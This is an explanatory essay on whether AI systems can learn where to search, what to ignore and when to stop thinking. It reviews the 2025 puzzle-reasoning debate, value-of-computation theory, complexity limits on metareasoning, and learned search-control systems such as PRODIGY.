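# Whether AI systems can learn where to look, what to ignore and when to stop

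## The limits on reasoning and the case for learned judgement

Some problems take many steps to solve, and each step offers more options than anyone has time to try. A chess player usually has about thirty legal moves, and a mathematician looking for a proof has no fixed list of options. Experts solve such problems by examining very few options, and they often choose the right ones to examine. Psychologists treat this selection as part of metacognition, which means observing one's own thinking (monitoring) and using those observations to direct it (metacognitive control). Object-level work consists of the steps taken on the problem itself. Search control is the set of rules or learned preferences that determine which options a search examines, and in what order.

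Since late 2024, AI companies have sold systems that write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer. These systems also fail on large enough problems, and researchers disagree about why. More computing power will help if the cause is mostly a shortage of it. But if part of the cause is bad judgement about where to use that power, a system might learn to solve larger problems by improving its judgement, as people seem to.

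### Language models and chains of reasoning

A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) describe how the model generates one token from the text it has so far, adds it to that text, and runs again on the result. The text available to the model at any moment is its context window. Windows now commonly run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, but they are finite, and a single answer normally has a lower limit. The budget for a problem is the computation a system may use on it, counted in tokens, model calls or money.

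A base model is trained only to predict text. It still tends to do better on a question with several steps if it first writes out the intermediate steps, called a chain of reasoning. This helps because the model then predicts later tokens from text that includes those steps. A reasoning model is trained further to write a long chain before it answers.

Much of that training is reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. For mathematics and programming, the reward can be automatic. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and rewards the model only if it passes, so nobody has to grade the working. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its openly released model R1 that this method could match the closed reasoning models of the time. Because the reward does not depend on when the model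 backs up, checks a result or gives up, training strengthens such habits only to the extent that they accompany right answers.

### Three kinds of limit

Three kinds of limit can cause a system to fail on a long problem. First, the problem may be hard for every method. Computer scientists have good reason to think that, for some families of problems, no procedure can handle every large case, and some puzzles have no solution. Second, the system may lack resources, for example because a correct answer takes more tokens than it is allowed to write. Third, it may lack skill, and use its tokens on hopeless options, make a mistake partway through a procedure without catching it, or stop with most of its budget unused.

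Extra computing power makes up for a shortage of resources but does little for a problem that is hard for everyone, while training or a better procedure addresses a lack of skill. In practice skill and resources overlap, since a skilled searcher needs less computation for the same problem. The failures also look alike from outside, because each produces a wrong answer or no answer. A well-known dispute in 2025 shows how easily people can mistake one limit for another.

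### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

The dispute began in June 2025 with a set of puzzle experiments from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of *n* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacking blocks. They compared reasoning models with closely related models that answer without long reasoning, let each write up to 64,000 tokens, and checked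 every move with a simulator.

The plain models did as well as the reasoning models, or better, on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but past a certain size both scored zero. Near that size, the reasoning models wrote less, though they had plenty of token budget left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves on a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong after four moves of a River Crossing puzzle that takes eleven. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be encountering fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

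Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that the model Claude Opus largely wrote. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a three-seat boat, and the Apple team had scored those cases as failures. The longest Hanoi answers also did not fit in 64,000 tokens, which at about ten tokens a move is enough for twelve disks but not thirteen. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks, which would take about 330,000 tokens to write out. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

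*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) reports that without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini repeatedly failed on crossings that can be solved, and sometimes answered that they were logically impossible. With a Python interpreter, it solved a crossing of twenty pairs in a four-seat boat, switching methods after its own simulation showed that the first was wrong. GPT-4o, an older model without the reasoning training, had the same interpreter but followed a faulty plan to an invalid answer. A case study of two models is limited evidence, but here the interpreter alone was plainly not enough. The successful run also included a check and a change of plan, which are monitoring and control in the sense above.

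Lawsen conceded that output limits do not explain every failure, because most of the models collapsed before nine disks, where the whole solution takes about 5,000 tokens. The Apple team's revised paper drops towers above twelve disks and crossings of six pairs or more. It also reports that on eight disks the first wrong move comes at around move 40 of 255. A length cap alone cannot explain an illegal move that early. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and restarting from the position it reached. The model still failed at around eight disks. It solved the river crossing with a hundred pairs and a four-seat boat, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where very few sequences of trips work. On that puzzle, the number of moves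 mattered less than how few of the possible moves were safe.

So part of the collapse was lack of skill, which later work has split into two faults. One is unreliable execution. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution without planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. When the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within fifteen turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the team planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell. Reasoning models were not affected by earlier mistakes in this way, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single answer, against 432 for the runner-up.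 *LEAD* (2026) also separates planning from execution, using Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The prompt supplies the best strategy and the model writes out each move with the position that follows, which shows whether it chose a wrong move or lost track of the board.

If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a task of *t* steps succeeds with probability *pᵗ*, and the longest task a system completes with probability *s* has about ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. At 99.9%, the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi perfectly is 77% with eight disks, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. On a chart this looks like a sudden drop in ability, even though the system is equally accurate per step at every size.

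In the broadest recent test, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report abrupt drops in performance across nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, for a set of models that includes GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They interpret the abruptness as a sign of shallow pattern matching because they expect a model running a real algorithm to decline gradually. But by the arithmetic above, a small, steady error rate also produces an abrupt drop, at least on puzzles whose solutions double in length with each added piece, so the abruptness of the drops, though real, does not establish their cause.

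The other fault is misjudged effort. Lawsen had guessed that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write, and Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Lost in Context*. They gave six models Hanoi puzzles of up to twelve disks, all of which fit within the models' output limits, and had a panel of other models check the chains of reasoning for statements that the task was too long to finish. The share of failed attempts that ended this way was 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 66% for DeepSeek-R1, 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 20% for o4-mini, 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models overestimated their token use by about 24% in attempts with such statements and underestimated it by 19% in attempts without them. Because the team asked for the estimates only after the answers, the results cannot show that bad estimates caused the models to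 stop. But they do show that some models failed these puzzles mostly because they quit.

Igbinedion and colleagues then trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions without such statements. They trained it on towers with an even number of disks and tested it on towers with an odd number. At seven disks, the rate of these statements fell from 63% to 34%. Accuracy rose only from 3% to 7%, or one more puzzle solved out of thirty, because the model mostly failed in other ways when it didn't give up.

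Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, addressed the execution problem from outside the model. Their system solved the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake, using small models with no reasoning training. It makes a separate call for each move and repeats the call until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes. The skill lies largely in the harness, the program that controls when a model is called, what input it receives and what happens to its output. People designed that harness and decided what would count as a step.

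By late 2026, little is left of the claim that these puzzles revealed a barrier to reasoning itself. The six-pair crossings were impossible, and the solutions for the tallest towers did not fit within the models' budgets. With a short program or a vote on every move, systems can solve the Tower of Hanoi at sizes far beyond the reported collapse. The finding that models go wrong well within their budgets has held up across several teams. It is less clear whether it holds for the newest models, since those tested, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, have already been superseded. The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of judgement about where to look, because a simple rule gives the best next move and anyone who has the rule doesn't need to search.

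### The arithmetic of search

Most interesting problems have no such rule. Suppose a problem has eight steps with 30 options at each, and only one path leads to the solution. There are 30⁸ paths, about 656 billion. A searcher who keeps three options at every step has 3⁸ = 6,561 paths left, one hundred-millionth of the total. If the searcher picks the three at random, the chance that the correct path is still included is one in a hundred million. If the searcher instead keeps the right option with probability 0.95 at each step, the correct path survives all eight steps with probability 0.95⁸, about 0.66.

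Judgement of that quality must also use little computation. The narrow search still passes through 3,280 branch points, and at each one it must assess 30 options to choose three, which makes 98,400 assessments. Most of the saving remains if each assessment takes as much computation as following an option to its end, but none remains if it takes ten million times as much.

Learned judgement lets a search go much deeper, but it does not remove the limit on depth. A search that can examine *B* paths and keeps *b* options per step reaches a depth of ln *B* / ln *b* steps. With 656 billion paths, cutting the options per step from 30 to three about triples the depth, from 8 steps to 24. Each further step still triples the number of paths, so growth remains exponential. The solution is also more likely to be lost in a deeper search. If each cut has a 0.95 chance of keeping it, the chance of still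 having it falls from 0.66 after eight cuts to 0.29 after 24. Keeping that chance at 0.66 after 24 cuts would require the searcher to be right 98.3% of the time at each cut. The alternative is to keep more options, but keeping five per step instead of three increases the number of paths in an eight-step search from 6,561 to 390,625.

### What chess masters see

The classic evidence on how people cope with these limits comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked grandmasters and lesser players to think aloud while they chose a move in an unfamiliar position. His study appeared in Dutch in 1946 and in English in 1965, as *Thought and Choice in Chess*. The grandmasters chose better moves, but they did not look much further ahead than the others or examine many more possibilities. They looked at dozens of positions, while even a short exhaustive search would need thousands,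 and the good moves tended to be among those they considered early. When de Groot showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory, masters got it almost entirely right and weaker players did much worse.

In 1973 the American psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. The master put back about sixteen of some two dozen pieces, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. As a control, Chase and Simon also showed them pieces scattered at random, and the master did no better than the beginner. So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon argued that masters see familiar groups of pieces, which they named chunks, and that each chunk brings plausible moves to mind. They estimated that a master learns tens of thousands of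 these patterns over years of play.

Later work by Simon himself and Fernand Gobet found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, and other studies have found that stronger players do search somewhat deeper. Three players is also a very small sample. But the finding that the skill depends on familiar kinds of chess positions has held up. An AI system that learned judgement in the same way might develop separate skills for geometry and debugging, with little that carries over between tasks.

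### The argument in premises

The case for learned judgement in machines rests on an analogy with these experts, and it is easier to examine in premises.

1. **Experts face the same explosion of possible steps that machines do.** Results on which problems are hard for any method, and on what a further step of thought is worth, test this premise.
2. **Experts cope by judging which few steps are relevant.** For machines, the matching evidence comes from experiments that add irrelevant material to a problem and measure the damage.
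3. **That judgement comes from experience.** Programs that learn search control for games and proofs put this to the test, because some of them start with no human examples at all.
4. **Learning systems can have experience of the kind that teaches it.** Evidence on what RL teaches reasoning models bears on this, and so does evidence on stopping, on looking things up and on combining partial results. The severest test is research taste, meaning judgement about which questions, ideas or experiments are worth the effort, where feedback is slow and rare.

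If all four premises hold, learning systems can acquire judgement that takes them further than more computation alone would. The chess studies support the second premise well, and the third for chess. The first needs qualifying because a computer can examine millions of positions while a grandmaster examines dozens, so judgement starts to help at a different point for a machine. Johnson and colleagues raise the same possibility, noting that human metacognition largely serves to save scarce mental effort and that AI systems might rationally use far more.

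Johnson and colleagues mainly dispute the third premise. They define wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which resist analytic techniques such as optimisation. Besides an explosion of possibilities, their sources of intractability include values that share no common scale, outcomes that nobody can enumerate, and situations far outside past experience. Wise people use two kinds of strategy on such problems. Object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, produce candidate answers. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones by seeking missing information, settling conflicts between rules, and checking whether the outcome makes sense. One of their examples is a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

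Johnson and colleagues suspect that people learn their object-level strategies from experience but owe their metacognitive abilities mainly to evolution. On that view, a chess master learns patterns through experience, but the ability to notice that none of them fits is mainly innate. They therefore doubt that experience alone will train metacognition in machines. Typical training scores only a model's outputs, not how it reached them, so a model could learn to copy wise decisions without the reasoning behind them. One remedy they suggest is to have a model produce both a strategy and an answer, and to reward it only when both are correct. They also allow that no amount of training will be enough without changes to the design of the models.

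This is an opinion article, and they call their division between evolved and learned abilities a starting point. They are most interested in the metacognition people use to weigh several viewpoints on problems with no agreed answer, which they distinguish from checking one's reasoning on tasks with a clear standard of accuracy. The objection should therefore be strongest where no program can check the result, but it has some support even on puzzles. When Igbinedion and colleagues trained a second copy of their small model on correct solutions of every kind, including those with statements about running out of room, its accuracy on five-disk towers fell from 77% to 47%. The copy trained only on solutions without such statements reached 83%. Both copies had the same amount of training data, all of it correct, and differed only in whether someone had also selected the solutions for how the model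 reached them.

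## The value and cost of a further step of thought

A step of thinking uses time or computation, and it is worthwhile only if it leads to a better choice. In the late 1980s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined a quantity that a program can estimate, called the value of computation. It is the improvement in the final decision that an agent can expect from a further step of thinking, minus a penalty for the time or computation the step uses. The agent should take the step with the highest value, or stop thinking and act when no step has a positive value. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) trace the idea to the 1960s, when James Matheson extended a theory of the value of information to cover computation and I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control search in chess.

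### Thinking as a series of choices

Suppose an agent must choose between option A, worth 5, and option B, worth 0 or 8 with equal chance. B is worth 4 on average, so an agent that stops here takes A and gets 5. If it first finds out what B is worth, half the time it takes B and gets 8, and half the time it takes A and gets 5. The average is 6.5, so finding out adds 1.5 and is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

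If B is fixed at 4 and A is worth 4.5 or 5.5, the agent takes A either way. Learning A's exact value would make the agent's beliefs more accurate, but no answer would change its choice. The information is therefore worth nothing here, which is the formal sense in which the agent can ignore it.

Hay and colleagues describe such problems as a metalevel decision process. Its states are the agent's beliefs, given the results of its computations so far. In each state the agent can stop or run a computation, which costs *c* and leads to a new state. When it stops, its reward is the expected value of the option that looks best. If the agent runs *N* computations before stopping, its average total reward is therefore the expected value of the chosen option minus *c* × *N*. In the example, stopping at the start gives a reward of 5, while finding out about B costs *c* and leads with equal chance to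 a state where stopping gives 5 or one where it gives 8. To model a fixed budget, the state can also include the amount already used.

The reward for stopping depends on the agent's own estimates. An agent that becomes more confident without becoming more accurate would count that as an improvement, so the method works well only to the extent that the agent's beliefs are accurate.

Hay and colleagues proved that the number of computations an ideal agent performs cannot, on average, exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the first example, perfect information is worth 1.5, so at a cost of 0.1 the average is at most 15. A single run can go on much longer. In one of their cases, an agent knows that one option succeeds half the time and that the other succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. If the cost of a simulation is low enough, the best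 policy is to keep simulating the uncertain option while its counts of successes and failures differ by at most one, so the number of simulations has no fixed limit. The agent can be right to continue even after its simulations have cost more than the decision is worth, because past costs don't affect the value of the next simulation.

They also showed that the most useful inspection depends on the alternatives. Suppose an agent can choose option 1, worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2, worth 0.25 or 1.75, or a fallback of known value. Inspecting either option costs 0.2. If the fallback is very poor, the agent should inspect option 1 first, because it would prefer option 2 to option 1's average of zero even if option 2 were worth only 0.25. If the fallback is worth 1, the agent should inspect option 2 first, because it would now take the fallback if option 2 were worth 0.25. A program that gave each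 inspection a fixed relevance score would get one of these cases wrong.

### Why looking one step ahead fails

The exact value of a step of computation depends on all the later steps it makes worthwhile. This is usually too hard to calculate, so Russell and Wefald treated each step as if it were the last.

An agent that plans only one observation ahead can stop too early. Suppose option A is worth 6.5, and option B is the sum of two hidden parts, each equally likely to be 0 or 4. If the agent learns that one part is 4, B's expected value rises only to 6, and if the part is 0, it falls to 2. The agent would choose A either way, so it stops immediately. But if it observed one part, and then the second whenever the first was 4, it would find that B is worth 8 a quarter of the time and gain 1.5 by switching. This plan adds 0.375 on average and takes 1.5 observations on average, so it is worthwhile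 whenever the penalty per observation is less than 0.25.

Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule never continues thinking when the best policy would stop. However, it often stops too early. It works well when each step improves the decision less than the previous one did, and badly when it takes several steps together to change the decision.

Even so, using the one-step assumption to control search can be much better than no control. Russell and Wefald concede in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that the assumption is untenable in general, but their Othello program used it to choose what to examine and soundly beat alpha-beta search. Alpha-beta, the standard method, skips only moves that provably cannot affect the choice. Both programs judged positions the same way, and Russell and Wefald's examined significantly fewer.

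### Perfect control is out of reach

If one step is too few, a program could try to plan its thinking perfectly. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that this is hard even in very simple settings. Their results use two standard classes of difficulty, NP-hard and PSPACE-hard. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for a huge family of others, including finding the best way to pack a bag, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. PSPACE-hard problems are probably harder still. They are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

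They examined three tasks:

- **Dividing time among several problems**, when each has an algorithm whose answer improves as it runs. This is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is easy to check. It remains so even if the agent knows exactly how much each extra hour will improve each answer.
- **Choosing which options to evaluate** before picking one. This is NP-hard even if each evaluation takes a single step with two possible results, and the options can only be worth −1, 0 or 1.
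- **Choosing which questions to ask** to find out what situation the agent is in. This is NP-hard when each situation allows only one answer to each question, and PSPACE-hard in general.

Their examples show why the problem is difficult. A newspaper has until morning to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, it should spend three on one city and two on another, for a saving of 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city, for a saving of 4, so one more hour changes the whole plan. The problem becomes easy if each extra hour helps less than the last, but many algorithms don't meet this condition because they improve nothing during an initial set-up phase.

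In another example, the best first test depends on how many tests a robot has time for. The robot stands at a gap that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because no other single test can settle what the gap is. If it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen, then choose the second test based on what it hears.

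Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, studied an agent that must plan while the world changes, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each moment the rover either acts on its current plan or lets its planning program run a little longer. They proved that finding the best schedule of thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than running the planner to the end. However, their proof constructs the schedule by running the planner to the end and recording every stage, so the rover has its finished plan before it has the schedule. They conclude that this metareasoning, or deciding when to think and when to act, takes appreciably more computation than solving the original problem. The rover would then have to decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which is a new problem requiring even more computation, and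 the same difficulty would arise at every level above.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes the regress in general terms. An agent without the resources to find the best policy might instead look for the policy that is best after accounting for the resources needed to evaluate it. But that search also takes resources, and accounting for those creates yet another search.

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) overstates a result by Lin and colleagues, citing it as proof that optimal metareasoning is harder than optimal reasoning. Their theorem sets only an upper limit on the difficulty of metareasoning, and the extra difficulty appears in their discussion of the theorem. Sezener's practical conclusion is sounder. An agent with a good planner may do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it could have reached the same decision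 with less computation, while a modest amount of metareasoning can do better than either. Programs that learn rules for search face the same trade-off whenever testing a rule takes more computation than the rule saves.

One way out of the regress is to judge the agent's whole program instead of asking whether each decision was worth the thought. Russell and Subramanian propose this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, judging the program by how well it does on the machine and in the environment the agent actually has. A designer or a training process can then choose a rule for directing thought in advance, and the agent follows it. Finding the rule still takes work, but only once, and the work is worthwhile if the agent will use the rule many times.

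### Processes without a shortcut

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram raises a different obstacle. To decide whether a computation is worth running, an agent needs some idea of what it will produce, and has to get that idea with less computation than the full run would take. Wolfram argues that this is impossible for many processes. Even someone who knows all the rules has to work through the steps one by one to find the outcome. He calls this computational irreducibility, and holds that it limits AI systems as much as people.

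As an illustration, Wolfram trained a neural network on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly change colour according to a fixed local rule. The network saw 32 million examples and had to continue new patterns without applying the rule. It was mostly right on simple parts of the pattern but usually produced only a rough likeness of complicated ones. The network was small by current standards, with about 800,000 parameters, so the experiment does not show what a larger network could learn. The general argument rests on Wolfram's proposed principle that nearly all complicated processes are equally sophisticated as computations, which has not been proved in general.

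Wolfram also argues that every irreducible process contains endless "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that take limited effort to predict. Scientists work mostly within such pockets, and Wolfram expects AI to help find more of them.

### What these limits leave open

The hardness results concern the worst case. If NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as is widely believed, any fast method for directing thought must fail on some problems, but an agent may rarely or never meet those. Conitzer and Sandholm write that their results are not meant as an argument against metareasoning, and they recommend fast methods for special cases and approximate ones for the rest. Lin and colleagues suggest predicting a planner's progress from regularities in how it works, instead of simulating it. A learned rule can succeed without working on every problem, because it only has to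 exploit regularities in the problems that the system meets.

The same limits apply to people. Chess masters lose nearly all their advantage in memory on random boards, as we would expect if their judgement depends on regularities that those boards lack. This similarity between machines and experts supports the first premise of the argument from experts, but it also means that success on familiar problems is weak evidence of success on unfamiliar ones.

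### Learning the value of computation

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, showed how a program can learn such a rule. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, starts from three quantities that are easier to work out than the true benefit of a computation. The first is the benefit if the agent stops immediately afterwards, as the one-step rule assumes. The second is the benefit of learning everything. The true benefit lies between these two if more thinking never makes the decision worse. The third is the benefit of learning everything relevant to the options the computation concerns.

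The program estimates the value of a computation as a weighted average of these three benefits, minus a weighted cost. Training tries different weights on practice problems and keeps those that give the best results after costs. Only three free numbers have to be found, so a few thousand practice problems can be enough.

The example with two hidden parts shows how this fixes the one-step rule. At the start, the one-step benefit of learning a part is zero, while perfect information is worth 0.375. With two thirds of the weight on perfect information and one third on the one-step benefit, the estimate is 0.25 minus the cost of a look. The agent therefore looks when a look costs less than 0.25, which is the correct threshold. If the first part is 0, every benefit drops to zero and the agent stops.

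Callaway and colleagues tested the method on small artificial problems, where they could often compute the best possible policy for comparison. In one, the agent could simulate two to five options, up to a limit, before choosing one. In another, it planned a route through a branching tree and could reveal the reward at each point for a penalty. The scores below are average rewards after subtracting the penalties for thinking. The "one option at a time" rule evaluates computations several steps ahead, but only those about a single option or, in the trees, about related routes.

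| How the agent decides what to compute | Choosing between options | Planning in trees |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| One option at a time | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One step ahead | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Think as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The learned policy reached 99.1% of the best possible score in the choice problem, and 98.4% on trees small enough for the team to compute the optimum. Thinking as much as possible did far worse than either form of control, and in the trees the penalty for thinking exceeded the reward it gained. A general-purpose deep learning method scored only 0.58 on the choice problem, although it trained on more than five times as many examples. The learned policy's success therefore depended heavily on the three quantities that people had supplied, which the program only had to learn to weigh.

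These scores leave out the computation that the metareasoning itself uses. To include it, Callaway and colleagues imagined an official with 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Each simulation covers one city and takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Evacuating a city counts as a loss of 1, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits counts as a loss of 20. At first each city has a 10% risk of serious damage, so staying has an expected loss of 2 and evacuation is better. One reassuring simulation cuts the risk to 5%, which makes the two choices equal, and a second makes staying better. Under the one-step rule, the first simulation would have no value.

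The learned rule took a few thousandths of a second to pick each simulation. Even when the team counted more time than that against it, the rule beat spreading simulations evenly across the cities for every simulation length they tried. The scenario is hypothetical, and it favours the rule because choosing a simulation takes almost no time compared with running one. The advantage would shrink if choosing took nearly as long as running.

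The original method also scales badly. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, found that eight hours of computing was enough only for planning problems with up to 36 locations. They raised the limit to 540 by making the program choose a destination first and then plan a route to it, and by simplifying its calculations. Splitting the problem this way relies on destinations differing more in value than routes do. When the spread of values among destinations fell to about a third of the spread along the routes, the split method scored 10% below the unsplit one.

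In a riskier version, every route to a destination passed through a point with a 10% chance of a loss of 1,500. A program that could not change its destination averaged −80, while one that could switch after discovering the loss averaged 51. Surprisingly, the one-step rule did as well as the learned weights on the main benchmarks, scoring about 206 with five destinations. In these problems, a single look at a destination can easily change which one the program chooses. How much an agent gains from planning its thinking ahead depends on the kind of problem.

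### Teaching the strategies to people

Strategies that are optimal in this sense can also be taught. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) had people guide a spider across a web with hidden rewards. People could click to reveal a reward for $1, which made each step of their planning visible. Gains or losses were at most $4 at the first step and $8 at the second, but $24 or $48 at the third. The team computed the best strategy exactly, without the learned approximation. It is to check the final destinations first and, on finding one worth $48, go there without checking the points on the way, since even the worst route there pays $36, as much as the best route to a destination worth $24.

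One group of participants got feedback on their clicks, with a short enforced wait after a poor one. A second group was told only which moves would have been better, and a third practised without feedback. On a later test, scored from 0 (random choice) to 100 (optimal play), the first group averaged 94.4, the second 73.5 and the third 77.0. On a larger planning task a day later, people who had feedback on how they planned scored 81.2 points, against 57.6 for those who had only practised. The advantage was much smaller when they had to plan a road trip by looking up hotel prices. In another experiment, people kept using the strategy they had learned in a setting where it no longer gave any particular advantage.

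People in all three groups gradually learned to start from the destination, so experience alone did teach them some control over their thinking. This partly answers the doubt that Johnson and colleagues raised about learning metacognition from experience. But feedback on the process taught that control much better than feedback on the outcome, which fits their proposal to reward a model's strategy along with its answer.

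Approximate strategies can also be useful for teaching. Consul and colleagues showed people demonstrations of the strategy their divided method had found for a task with ten destinations. These people averaged 204 points per trial, compared with 177 for people who had only practised. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, converted learned policies into flowcharts, which improved people's planning more than training with performance feedback did. At least on these small tasks, the programs found rules simple enough for people to follow.

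### Where the theory meets language models

Newer systems learn the value of a further step inside a neural network. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a planner that imagines the results of possible actions and can refine each imagined step up to four times. A small separate network estimates how much the next refinement would reduce the prediction error, and the planner continues while the estimate stays above a threshold. During training, this network learns to match the measured reduction in error. Measuring the reduction takes little computation, but this training rewards accuracy whether or not it affects a decision. In the example where A was worth 4.5 or 5.5, even a perfectly accurate answer had no value because it would not have changed the decision.

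Language models also break the classical theory's assumption that a computation can do no harm beyond the time and resources it uses, because the agent can always ignore the result. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that extra computation can do harm in agents built on language models. One plausible reason is that a model predicts each token from everything in its context, including its own bad intermediate results. In the running-total experiment of Sinha and colleagues, planted mistakes lowered the later accuracy of many models. If extra computation can do harm, its true benefit may also fall below the lower bound that Bayesian metalevel policy search relies on.

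The same work found that a model's uncertainty is an unreliable guide to when more thinking will help. When the model was less certain, extra computation helped more in some situations and less in others. The mix varied with the task and the model, so a rule such as "think longer when unsure" could work for one system but backfire for another.

Reasoning models also don't seem to weigh the stakes very carefully. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which such models divided a shared token budget and responded only weakly to the number of points on offer. An agent guided by the value of computation would respond strongly. In the first example of this section, doubling the value of every option doubles the value of finding out about B, from 1.5 to 3.

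## Learning where to search in planning, games and proofs

Programs have learned rules for directing their own search since the 1980s. A trade-off soon emerged in the early programs between the time a rule saved and the time it took to test.

### PRODIGY and the utility problem

Jaime Carbonell and Steven Minton designed PRODIGY, a planner meant to improve with practice. A planner receives a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions with their conditions and effects, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues (1995), in *Integrating Planning and Learning*, give the example of a drill press. To put a hole in a metal part, the machine needs one bit to make a small guiding spot and another to drill deeper, and it must be holding the part and the right bit each time. PRODIGY works backwards from the goal. At each point it must choose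 which unmet condition to work on, which action to meet it with and which objects to use, and a bad choice can lead to a long search that finds no plan.

Control rules guide these choices. A select rule limits the planner to certain options, a reject rule removes an option, and a prefer rule changes the order in which the planner tries them. When two parts need holes and one of them is already in the press, one prefer rule from the workshop puts that part first. A bad prefer rule only delays the solution, but a bad select or reject rule can remove it from the search.

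PRODIGY learned such rules by analyzing the record of its own search. It learned from solutions, failures, and cases where work on one goal interfered with another (Minton and Carbonell, 1987, *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules*). For each instructive choice, it used descriptions of the domain and of the planner itself to prove that the choice had to turn out as it did. It then turned the conditions the proof relied on into a general rule. Minton's example of a useful rule is "Don't try to stack a block on itself." PRODIGY can learn this rule from a single failure with one block, because the proof does not depend on which block it was.

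A planner with hundreds of rules has to check their conditions at every decision. Minton therefore gave each rule a utility, which University of Minnesota Duluth's *Explanation-Based Learning*, a set of lecture notes, states as

utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of testing.

Suppose a rule saves 2 seconds in one problem out of 50, and testing it takes 0.05 seconds per problem. Its average saving is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 seconds, so its utility, the average saving minus the testing time, is −0.01 seconds. The planner is slower with the rule, even though the rule is correct and sometimes helps a great deal. If the planner tests the rule at ten decision points per problem, it loses an average of 0.46 seconds per problem. This is the value of computation from the previous section, applied to a rule instead of a single step of thought. Rules that almost apply are especially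 wasteful, because the planner checks most of their conditions before it finds one that fails.

PRODIGY simplified its new rules, monitored them on practice problems and discarded those that took more time to use than they saved. In *Book Review*, a review of Minton's 1988 book, Zito-Wolf (1991) reports that it typically kept about 20% of them. Minton tested it on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. The learned rules made the planner two to three times as fast, close to its speed with rules written by people. PRODIGY learned most of the useful rules from failures and from goals that interfered with each other. The learning also used some human knowledge. When Minton left out the facts about the blocks world that PRODIGY used to simplify its rules, its performance after learning fell by about 30%.

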